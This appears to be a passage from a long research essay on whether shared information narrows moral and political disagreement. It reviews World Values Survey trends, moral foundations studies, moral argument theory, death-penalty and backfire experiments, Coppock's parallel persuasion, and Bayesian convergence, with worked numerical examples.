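| Divorce justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.59 |
| Homosexuality justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
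| Responsibility important in children | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34 → 5 points |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canada changed faster, so the gap between them grew by half. The direction of change alone would have suggested that Hong Kong was following Canada. The last row shows a large convergence. Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes throughout, about $25,000 per person in 2000 and twice that in 2020, so getting richer together did not by itself bring their values closer or drive them apart.

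Panel conditioning can't have affected the result, because each wave had new respondents. But different countries took part in different waves, and few took part in the first. If later waves added more unusual countries, values would seem to diverge even if no country had changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with a fixed set of 33 countries. Those countries' values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. So the divergence is real, but most of it happened before the 2010s.

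The divergence is also between countries, each of which counts once, whatever its population. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement among people within the same country, which rose in some countries and fell in others. Countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. For instance, Swedes and Norwegians have reached broad agreement on divorce and abortion, which sets their countries apart. A country as divided as India or South Africa can look typical because its internal differences cancel out in the average.

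Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike in their values. The standardized association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Wealth remained the strongest predictor of similarity, and countries with similar religions also had similar values.

*World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the divergence may not last, because elites around the world are probably closer to the Western trend than their compatriots are, and the rest of a population tends to follow its elites eventually. The gap has stopped growing since the 2000s, which is compatible with this forecast but does not yet show that the gap is closing.

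These results are evidence against the idea that schooling, wealth and foreign media automatically bring values together. They are much weaker evidence about deliberation, because Pakistanis and Australians did not read the same balanced briefing or question the same experts during those forty years, and most never discussed divorce with anyone from the other country.

### Europe after the Cold War

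Europe is a useful test because many of its countries chose to join a common political project. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) compared 46 European and former Soviet countries between about 1990 and 2014. They scored each country from 0 to 100 on emancipative values, combining answers to questions about children's independence, equality between the sexes, sexual and reproductive freedom, and people's say in public decisions.

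At the start, a country's side of the old Iron Curtain predicted these values poorly. Belarusians scored higher than the French or Italians, and Russia scored about the same as Belgium. Over the following two decades the average score rose from 42.7 to 48.1, but the gaps between countries also widened. The standard deviation grew from 8.8 to 10.5, a 43% increase in variance.

Historically Protestant countries gained 0.40 points a year and Catholic countries about 0.50. Orthodox countries hardly changed, and Muslim countries lost 0.12 points a year. The sharpest contrast was between countries aligned with the European Union, which gained 0.38 points a year, and members of the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union, which lost 0.28. At those rates, the gap between these two groups grows by 13 points in twenty years.

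Akaliyski and Welzel conclude that Catholic and Protestant Europe are converging, since the Catholic countries started lower on emancipative values and rose faster. But the difference in speed is only 0.10 points a year, with a standard error of 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance. The figures fit about as well with both groups becoming more emancipative while the gap between them stayed roughly the same. The evidence that the European Union and its eastern neighbours moved apart is much stronger.

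The authors attribute the split to identity. As emancipative values came to stand for the West, leaders who defined their countries against the West had a reason to reject those values, and governments that controlled schools and the media could spread that rejection. This would explain why Russia and Turkey moved away from these values even as their output per head more than quadrupled. The statistics can't establish that cause, because the authors classified countries by their 2019 alliances, after the surveys had ended, and a country's values may have influenced which alliance it joined. Once they adjusted for development and starting values, the differences linked to European Union status almost disappeared, though the Eurasian members still fell behind by 0.40 points a year.

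## Whether moral foundations are stable starting points or follow politics

Moral foundations theory is the best-known psychological account of why liberals and conservatives in the same country disagree about right and wrong. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and Haidt developed it with Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and others. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few moral intuitions, or foundations, but rely on them to different degrees. The original five are care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and tradition, and purity, which covers both physical disgust and a sense of the sacred. Researchers call care and fairness individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three binding foundations because they hold groups together.

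If the theory is right, information alone should leave much of the disagreement in place. Suppose a study shows that a proposed law would hurt nobody and treat everyone alike. Someone who judges laws only by harm and fairness would have no objection left, but someone who also cares whether the law undermines authority or permits something degrading could accept all the study's findings and still oppose it. The foundations would work like the weight w in the car-free city centre example, provided that they are stable and come before a person's politics.

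### What the questionnaire finds

The standard questionnaire has 30 questions, six for each foundation, answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Half the questions ask how relevant a consideration is to the person's moral judgments, for example whether some people were treated differently from others. The other half ask how much the person agrees with a statement, for example that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. A person's score for each foundation is the average of the six answers.

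Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, reported that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five foundations more evenly. In *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably*, Haidt (2016) reported how conservatism correlated with each foundation among 28,596 people, mostly Americans. The correlations were −0.29 for care, −0.43 for fairness, 0.43 for loyalty, 0.55 for authority and 0.54 for purity. Squaring them shows that conservatism shares about 30% of its variation with authority and under 9% with care, so many liberals care more about authority than many conservatives do.

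The correlation between moral foundations and political orientation also differs between groups. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues in which the correlations were close to zero in Black samples.

### Do the foundations lead or follow?

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), the political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues tested three predictions they drew from moral foundations theory. Foundation scores should be stable, changes in them should predict changes in a person's politics, and the scores should be partly heritable. They surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010, and found little support for any of the three predictions.

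Haidt, who had reviewed an earlier version of the paper, objected that the first survey had only two questions per foundation but 23 on ideology. He compared this to judging whether two mountains had changed by using a child's drawing of one and photographs of the other. In his own data, cutting each scale from six questions to those two lowered the scales' average reliability, a measure of how well answers to the questions on a scale agree, from 0.74 to 0.53.

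The effect on apparent stability is easy to calculate. If the errors in two surveys are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first survey × reliability of second)

The twins' second survey used a better scale, with a reliability of about 0.71 in Haidt's data, compared with 0.53 for the first. Even if nobody's foundations had changed, the two sets of scores would have correlated at only √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61. The low stability in the twin study is therefore weak evidence that people's foundations change.

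Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tested this again with three panels in *Ideology Justifies Morality*. The panels were made up of more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from an online marketplace for paid tasks, according to Penn State's announcement, *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*. Political attitudes were again more stable than foundation scores. According to the announcement, ideology also predicted foundations "two or three times better" than foundations predicted ideology. In their own summary, Hatemi and colleagues more cautiously report "some evidence" that political attitudes are the better predictor.

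Unequal measurement can produce this pattern too. Suppose that neither foundations nor ideology ever changes and that the two correlate at 0.6. A survey measures ideology perfectly but foundations with a reliability of 0.7. The first foundation score then correlates at 0.70 with the second and at about 0.50 with ideology. If a researcher predicts the second foundation score from the first score and ideology together, the standardized coefficient for ideology is

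(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.20

Foundation scores do not improve predictions of later ideology. Politics seems to shape morality even though neither has changed, because the ideology score contains information about the foundation that the first, noisy measurement missed.

Hatemi and colleagues say they took such concerns into account and found no sign that the questionnaire explained the earlier results. Their findings count against the view that moral foundations are fixed and politics follows from them. The findings are weaker evidence that politics shapes the foundations, and Hatemi points out that prediction doesn't prove causation.

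Haidt also rejects one of Smith's predictions. He argues that someone who grows more compassionate after travelling in a poor country need not change parties, because ideology is a social identity as well as a reflection of moral intuitions. This is plausible, but the weaker the connection between foundations and politics, the less the foundations can explain why political disagreements last.

Identity may also affect people's moral foundations. Talaifar and Swann (2019) argue that the moral gap between liberals and conservatives is smaller among people who feel deeply at one with their country.

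If moral foundations follow politics, they are not a permanent barrier to agreement, but political attitudes might be, since they were more stable than foundations in these panels. A narrowing gap in foundation scores would also be harder to interpret, because it could come from people changing their political loyalties without rethinking their values.

### The questionnaire in other countries

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews how poorly the original questionnaire works outside the West. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Answer patterns differ so much between countries that researchers may not be able to compare the scores. In many places, answers to the questions about a single foundation correlate poorly with one another.

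Atari and colleagues wrote a new 36-item questionnaire that drops the "relevance" format and splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution). They surveyed 3,902 people in 19 countries and used all six foundations together to predict conservatism.

| Foundation | Coefficient | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.11 |
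| Equality | −0.57 | −0.66 to −0.48 |
| Proportionality | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Loyalty | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Purity | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.25 |

Valuing equal shares and valuing earned shares correlate with political ideology in opposite directions, so combining them into a single fairness score partly hid a disagreement. A liberal and a conservative can both call fairness important when the liberal means equal shares and the conservative means earned ones.

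Atari and colleagues also checked whether the foundations divide into an individualizing and a binding group everywhere. In an American sample, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations another. Of the 19 countries, only Ireland and New Zealand showed the same division. Peru had a different division, pairing equality with purity, and in the other 16 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster. The division between individualizing and binding foundations may therefore exist mainly in some English-speaking countries.

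### Arguments that win over decades

People's opinions could converge even if their moral foundations continued to differ. Over 44 years of American polling, positions strongly linked to harm and fairness gained support among both liberals and conservatives. Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova and Kimmo Eriksson offer an explanation. According to their moral argument theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. A position that people can defend with the first kind of argument has an "argument advantage" and should slowly spread.

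Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, describe how they measure it. Participants answer a question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and then see a list of generic arguments, such as that someone is denied their rights. They tick the arguments that support their own answer and, separately, those they expect their opponents to use. For each argument about harm, violence, fairness or liberty, the researchers calculate

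share who tick it for the position − share who tick it for the opposite position

and the average of these differences is the position's argument advantage, from −1 to 1. If 60% think the rights argument supports a position and 20% think it supports the opposite, that argument contributes 0.4. Supporters and opponents of a position produce almost the same scores, and so do men and women.

The researchers then used polls up to 2010 to predict American opinion in 2018 on 63 issues. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. Predictions that started from 2016 were no better than extending past trends. The predictions from 2010 were also not true forecasts, because participants rated the arguments years later.

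In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. They recruited 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments. Across the issues, argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the speed and direction of change (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83). In the analyses they had planned in advance, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys and 0.54 (interval 0.04 to 0.83) for 15 issues from another. Acceptance of homosexuality had both the largest argument advantage and the fastest rise. The odds of a person accepting it nearly doubled each decade, which would take a country from 50% acceptance to about 66% in ten years.

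Some of the theory's predictions were also clearly wrong. It predicted growing support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support fell. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, although the opposite view has the argument advantage.

Even where the predictions succeed, the cause is uncertain. The researchers measured the arguments only recently, and people may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a position once it has become popular. Strimling and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time. Positions with stronger support from binding arguments also tended to lose support, with a correlation of −0.65. Harm and fairness arguments may have persuaded people, or declining religion and deference may have weakened the binding arguments.

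### Convergence with a delay

Whether this process makes liberals and conservatives agree depends on how long it has run. In the theory's computer model, nobody switches between liberal and conservative. In each round, some people hear an argument for someone else's opinion. Conservatives are equally open to persuasion in both directions, but liberals are more likely to adopt the position with the argument advantage than to give it up.

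Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold that position, q the share of liberals in the population, and k the chance that a person hears an argument multiplied by the chance that a persuadable person changes sides. Then

change in c = k × q × (l − c)

so conservatives as a group adopt the position only while liberals are ahead of them. If the argument advantage is as large as possible, liberals never give the position up, and

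change in l = k × (1 − l) × m

where m is the share of the whole population that holds it. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, k at 0.5 and both groups starting at 50%, the equations give these results:

| Round | Liberals in favour | Conservatives in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 73% | 53% | 20 points |
| 4 | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| 8 | 99% | 85% | 14 points |
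| 10 | 100% | 91% | 9 points |

A pollster would report polarization between the groups after comparing rounds 0 and 2, but convergence after comparing rounds 4 and 10. Between rounds 3 and 4 both groups rise by about 6 points, which looks like a parallel shift. Disagreement among all individuals falls throughout, because a growing majority holds the same view.

The model therefore predicts that people can come to agree that divorce is acceptable, for example, while still giving different weights to authority and purity. Because those weights have not converged, the same people could disagree again about the next moral issue.

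The same delay should appear between countries. Strimling and colleagues found that opinion moved faster towards the favoured positions in societies that rely more on individualizing foundations, and those societies were already ahead at the first survey. The gaps between countries would therefore widen for a time, as they did in the World Values Survey. The evidence that the gaps eventually close is weaker, because the correlation between argument advantage and change would look much the same if the leading countries stayed ahead indefinitely.

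Discussion may also affect liberals and conservatives differently. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) found in two large American surveys that the relationship between frequent political discussion and liberal moral opinions differed between the two groups.

### Changing attitudes without changing foundations

Experiments can test the theory's central assumption in minutes instead of decades. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments about nine issues. Individualizing arguments could persuade people across the political spectrum, while binding arguments worked mainly on conservatives. Respondents' foundation scores predicted which arguments would persuade them. Strimling says this gives public debate a moral tilt (Institute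 for Futures Studies, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*). The experiment supports the assumption, but the sample was small and changed survey answers may not last.

If foundations determine which arguments persuade people, advocates could choose their arguments to suit the audience. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied this technique, called moral reframing. An environmentalist who usually talks about harm to wildlife might instead tell conservatives about the contamination of forests and drinking water, which appeals to purity. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* applies the idea to elections. When reframing works, listeners can change their position without changing how much weight they give each foundation, so their attitudes converge even though their foundations don't.

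Tailoring moral arguments to an audience does not work reliably. Strimling and colleagues cite six experimental papers on the immediate effects of moral arguments and describe the results as mixed. The six include one by Feinberg and Willer and a 2023 replication with environmental messages. Another, by Peterson and Simonovits, refers in its title to the "limited benefits and potential costs" of justifications aimed at particular audiences.

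Whether successful reframing narrows a political gap depends on who hears the message. If a purity argument persuades conservatives to support an environmental law, they move closer to liberals who already support it. But if liberals also hear an equally effective argument about harm, both groups may become more favourable by the same amount, and the gap between them will stay the same.

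## What happens when people are only given information

The simplest way to test whether information narrows disagreement is to give people on both sides the same facts, with no discussion, and see whether their views move closer together. For decades, the best-known experiment of this kind suggested that their views move further apart.

### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies invented by the researchers, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

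The students first saw a card with one study's result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and its critics, judged its quality, explained their judgment in a short essay, and rated the change in their views again. After that they did the same for the other study. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the averages:

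| Reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only, study finding deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only, study finding none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full details, study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full details, study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After seeing only the results, both groups said their views had shifted in the direction of each result. Once they had read the details, each group said both studies had strengthened its original view, including the study that contradicted it.

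Students who supported the death penalty also thought the study that found deterrence was better conducted, by 3.1 points, while opponents preferred the other study by 1.8 points. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and later research supports it. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined many experiments on partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's politics. The average correlation was 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

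Lord and his colleagues concluded that social science research on heated issues "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate". But students who think poorly of a study can still be influenced by it, so this conclusion depends on the changes in their views that students reported.

### Problems with the design

The students estimated how much their own opinions had changed, which is hard to do accurately. An opponent of the death penalty who thought a study was poor might have reported a change just to protest against it. Several teams later repeated the experiment and compared people's stated opinions before and after, and none of them found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate people more extreme, but not often.

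The experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, wrote essays and answered the same questions several times, so the researchers couldn't tell which of these had changed the answers.

Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online with 118 people and found the same pattern. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points further in favour of it, and opponents 3.1 points further against it. Guess and Coppock therefore accept the original result as a record of what people say about themselves, but they don't accept that the evidence drove people apart.

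### Three experiments with random assignment

Guess and Coppock randomly assigned participants to read different sets of studies to measure the effect of the evidence itself. Some read two studies that found deterrence, some read two that found the opposite, and others read one of each, two inconclusive studies, or an inconclusive study and a conclusive one. Everyone then gave their opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. According to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects some of the published figures, 686 people took part.

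The closest test of the 1979 claim compares people who read one study on each side with people who read two inconclusive ones. If mixed evidence polarizes people, it should raise support for the death penalty among supporters and lower it among opponents. Guess and Coppock estimated small increases in both groups (0.19 and 0.06 points), which could be due to chance. Belief that the death penalty reduces crime was about 0.3 points higher in both groups.

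One-sided evidence had larger effects. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two studies finding deterrence believed in it about one point more than people who read two studies against it. But support for the death penalty differed by only 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. One would expect attitudes to change less than factual beliefs if people also care about retribution or the wrongness of killing. Opponents' attitudes may have changed less than supporters' partly because opponents averaged about 1.8 and had little room to move down the scale.

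In another experiment, 1,169 people each watched two videos and then said what the federal minimum wage should be. Compared with watching one video for an increase and one against, watching two in favour raised the average answer by $0.60 among opponents of an increase and by $1.40 among supporters. Watching two against lowered it by $0.70 among opponents and $1.70 among supporters. Both groups moved in the direction the videos argued, but supporters moved further, so the videos against an increase narrowed the gap between the groups by about a dollar. The videos in favour may have widened it by 80 cents, although that difference could be chance.

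The minimum-wage experiment also shows why the spread among individuals is worth examining separately. For one mixed pair of videos, the standard deviation of viewers' preferred wage was $4.28, compared with $2.77 among people who watched videos with no argument, so the variance was more than double. The standard deviations for the other three mixed pairs were smaller, from $2.94 to $3.32. Guess and Coppock point out that the spread would grow if some people reacted against the videos, but also if the videos persuaded some people more than others.

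The third experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando. Graphs that seemed to show gun laws failing reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them, but opinions otherwise hardly changed.

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. But these effects are group averages. Nobody can observe what the same person would have thought after reading something else, so a few people may have reacted against the evidence while most accepted it.

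### The backfire effect

When information strengthens the view it contradicts, political scientists call the effect backfire or backlash. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous in 2010 with an experiment on news stories about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, in which a correction seemed to reinforce the false belief. Guess and Coppock report that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tried 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found backfire in only one. Porter and Wood then tested more than fifty corrections for a book and found no backfire.

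Corrections can probably backfire, but experimenters rarely manage to make this happen. Nyhan and his colleagues did find that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who already disliked vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and a second experiment produced the same result.

### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) draws a general hypothesis from these results. He argues that almost everyone shifts their views slightly in the direction of the information they receive, and that people on opposite sides shift by about the same amount. A draft of the book (Coppock, 2021) lists 23 survey experiments on subjects including immigration, free trade, drone strikes and income inequality. Some are new, while others repeat or reanalyse earlier research. In 12 of them, researchers questioned people again later.

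The strong form of the hypothesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock accepts is easy to disprove. The weak form is only that information doesn't move different groups in opposite directions. None of his experiments contradicts the weak form.

An article, advertisement or summary of a study typically changes support for a policy by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remains. In the one experiment that followed people for 30 days, the effect did not shrink further after day 10.

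In one of the experiments, Coppock and his colleagues recruited 860 people through an online marketplace for paid tasks and 518 policy professionals, such as journalists and congressional staff. Some participants read a thousand-word newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who argued for taxing all incomes at a single rate of 14.5%. Participants rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among people who had read the article, with standard errors in brackets.

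| Participants | Immediately | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Online, Republicans | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.22) |
| Online, Democrats | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.15) |
| Professionals, Republicans | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.25) |
| Professionals, Democrats | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.13 (0.20) |

Coppock considers this clear evidence of parallel persuasion because both parties became more favourable. But among online respondents, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, and the difference is larger than chance would readily explain. Republicans already liked the flat tax more, by just over a point, so the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points, and the gap was still that much wider ten days later. The result fits the weak form of the hypothesis, but the two parties' shifts weren't parallel.

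In April 1998, opinion polls found that 32% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans believed President Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky. By the end of July, the figures were 46% and 84%. Both had risen 14 points, so the gap between the parties was still 38 points.

### Why shared evidence should eventually unite beliefs

Parallel persuasion seems to conflict with the idea that people who see the same evidence should come to agree. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how both can be true:

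posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a doubter gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and a believer gives it 0.8. Their odds are 0.25 and 4. A piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 0.75 and 12, which correspond to probabilities of 0.43 and 0.92. Further independent evidence of the same strength has these effects:

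| Pieces of evidence | Doubter | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The believer's odds are 16 times the doubter's at every step, so the two move in parallel when measured in log odds. Their probabilities converge because the believer's is already close to 1 and can barely rise. Whether people move in parallel can therefore depend on the scale.

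The gap doesn't always shrink at once. If two people begin at 0.1 and 0.4, the same evidence moves them to 0.25 and 0.67, which widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.42. The gap shrinks only as more evidence arrives.

Most survey experiments provide a single, weak piece of evidence. For a likelihood ratio close to 1,

change in probability ≈ p × (1 − p) × ln(likelihood ratio)

where p is the starting probability and ln is the natural logarithm. Since p × (1 − p) is 0.16 for both the doubter and the believer, they should move by nearly the same amount. With a likelihood ratio of 1.35, the doubter rises by 5.2 percentage points and the believer by 4.4, which is close to the typical effect in Coppock's experiments. The gap falls by less than one point, and most experiments are too small to detect that. Ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength would shrink it from 60 points to about 15.

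A single experiment that finds parallel movement therefore can't rule out long-run convergence. Nor does it show that convergence will happen, since real arguments often repeat one another and their effects fade. Comparing well-informed people with uninformed ones is a different test, because the well-informed have had years to accumulate evidence.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Two theorems give more exact conditions for agreement, and Freeborn and colleagues summarise both. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people's predictions will converge if both follow Bayes' rule, see the same complete, infinite sequence of evidence, and agree at the start about which events are possible. The theorem describes what happens in the limit of infinite evidence, so it doesn't establish how close their predictions will be after reading one article, or even after a lifetime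 of reading.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Democrats and Republicans don't meet the first condition, because they bring different assumptions to most political questions.

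Both theorems are about the probability of events, so they cannot settle how much clean air should count against lost trade. In the example of the car-free city centre, A gave clean air a weight of 0.7 and B gave it 0.3. If a study persuades them both that the benefit to the air is one point larger than they thought, A's support rises by 0.7 and B's by only 0.3. Both have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has widened by 0.4. If the study had instead shown that the cost to trade was one point smaller, B's support would have risen more than A's. A study that showed both would have raised each person's support by one point.

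More evidence about air and trade does not by itself change those weights. The political scientist Andrew Little raised this difficulty when he asked, "how can we do Bayes' rule on an attitude?"

### When people distrust the source

The doubter and the believer converged because both gave the evidence the same likelihood ratio. People who trust a source to different degrees will not. Suppose a source states that a claim is true, and the listener thinks such a source is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. Then

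likelihood ratio = r / (1 − r)

Suppose a source says that a claim is true. A listener who thinks the source is right three times in four triples their odds that the claim is true. One who thinks it is right half the time learns nothing. One who thinks it is right only a quarter of the time takes the statement as evidence against the claim and cuts their odds to a third. If a believer who starts at a probability of 0.8 thinks the source is right three times in four, and a doubter who starts at 0.2 thinks it is right only a quarter of the time, the statement moves them to 0.92 and 0.08.

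Ordinary distrust of a source isn't enough to make information backfire. Coppock (2019), an earlier draft of the book, gives the example of climate sceptics who think scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if the climate is warming and 0.98 if it is not. A report of warming still raises their belief in it from 1% to 1.01%. Their belief would fall only if they thought scientists were more likely to report warming when there was none than when there was.

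This may help explain why experimenters so rarely find backfire. Participants in the death-penalty and gun-control experiments read about invented researchers, whom they had little reason to distrust. Viewers of the Kavanaugh hearing, by contrast, had to decide which of two witnesses to believe, and Democrats and Republicans mostly believed different ones.

The same reasoning can account for biased assimilation. Coppock imagines sceptics who think that only 5% of climate studies are good, and that a good study would almost never find warming while a bad one usually would. They put the chance that a study is good below 0.1% if it finds warming and at 51% if it doesn't. They have applied Bayes' rule correctly to badly mistaken beliefs. A person can therefore rate unwelcome evidence as worthless and still shift their view slightly towards it.

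If differences in trust keep people apart, more evidence from the same source may do less good than agreement about which sources are reliable. In a short formal model, Freeborn and colleagues show that

gap in belief = leverage × gap in trust

where the trust is what each person has left after hearing the evidence, and leverage is how much more probable the claim is if the source is reliable than if it isn't. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.9 if the source is reliable and 0.3 if it isn't, so the leverage is 0.6. Someone who is 80% sure of the source will believe the claim with probability 0.78, and someone who is 30% sure will believe it with probability 0.48. They would agree about the claim if they agreed about the source.

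### What the critics say

In September 2023, five political scientists debated the book in a text chat that its author organised but did not join. The transcript is *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). Coppock's answers come from his drafts.

Diana Mutz asked how Coppock's book could offer any hope of consensus, since groups that move in parallel never meet. James Druckman agreed that the original gaps between groups would largely remain, and added that evidence might produce agreement about facts but not about policies when people's values differ. Coppock claims in his drafts that arguments are worth offering because they can change opponents' minds a little, but he doesn't promise consensus.

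John Sides questioned whether unequal movement should count as parallel. If one party moves two or three times as far as the other, the gap between them may grow or shrink substantially. Coppock replied that the comparison depends on the scale. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, but relative to where each party started, the Republican increase was larger (76% against 65%). This is a reasonable defence of the claim that both parties were open to persuasion, but it doesn't help the case for convergence, because the gap between them grew by 12 points.

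Sides and Eunji Kim also doubted that the experiments resemble ordinary politics, where messages usually come with group cues, or signs of which groups support a position. Coppock deliberately excludes these cues, but he accepts that they can push the parties in opposite directions and suggests that they may explain why Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on abortion since about 1990. Supporters and opponents of abortion may also have sorted themselves into different parties. Druckman pointed to Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), who found that partisans remained just as open to arguments when their party's leader took the opposite side. Cues may therefore add to disagreement without stopping information from persuading people.

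A bigger concern for Little was that people outside experiments see different information. If each side reads only its own newspapers, both can follow the evidence they see and still grow further apart in their opinions. Coppock makes the same point about an influential 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who reported that balanced information polarized opinion on gun control. Taber and Lodge let participants choose what to read, and most chose arguments from their own side.

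The critics also disputed what the results imply about motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. Little argued that motivated reasoning would usually weaken the effect of evidence, not reverse it, and might explain why people fail to converge. Druckman noted that the experiments neither measured nor changed anyone's motives. Coppock largely concedes this. He denies that people move away from evidence when they see it, but says he doesn't know whether they are following Bayes' rule, reasoning from motives or doing something else.

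### A new majority with the same disagreement

Information can change the result of a vote without bringing the two sides closer. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 35% of one and 61% of the other support a new law. Overall support is 48%, so the law would fail. Both parties then read an article that raises support by five points, a typical effect in Coppock's experiments. Support rises to 40% and 66%, and the law now has a majority of 53%. The parties are still 26 points apart, and disagreement among individuals has hardly changed, since the population was almost evenly split before and still is.

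The majority may not last. If between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days, overall support will be between 49.7% and 50.5%, and the result could depend on how soon people vote after reading the article.

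## Whether well-informed people disagree less

Reading an article or watching a video adds only a little to what someone already knows. To study the effects of more learning, researchers can compare people who have followed politics for years with people who have not, and check whether the more knowledgeable people disagree less. But the two groups also differ in many other ways.

### Simulating an informed public

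In the 1990s several American political scientists, including Michael Delli Carpini, Scott Keeter, Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus, used surveys to estimate what the public would think or how it would vote if everyone knew a lot about politics. The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Political Knowledge*, explains the method, which has four steps:

1. Survey people's opinions, their traits (such as age, income and education) and their political knowledge, using a short factual test.
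2. Fit a statistical model that predicts opinion from knowledge, traits and the interactions between them. The interactions allow knowledge to make a different difference to, say, rich and poor people.
3. Leave everyone's traits as they are, raise everyone's knowledge to the maximum, and use the model to predict their opinions again.
4. Compare the predicted opinions with the real ones. Researchers call the difference an information effect.

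"Fully informed" here means only getting full marks on the test. A British test might ask whether the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation. Critics object that voters can choose sensibly without knowing such things. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the questions work like a medical test, which can detect a condition without measuring anything essential to it. People's answers usually show whether they follow politics.

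### An example with invented figures

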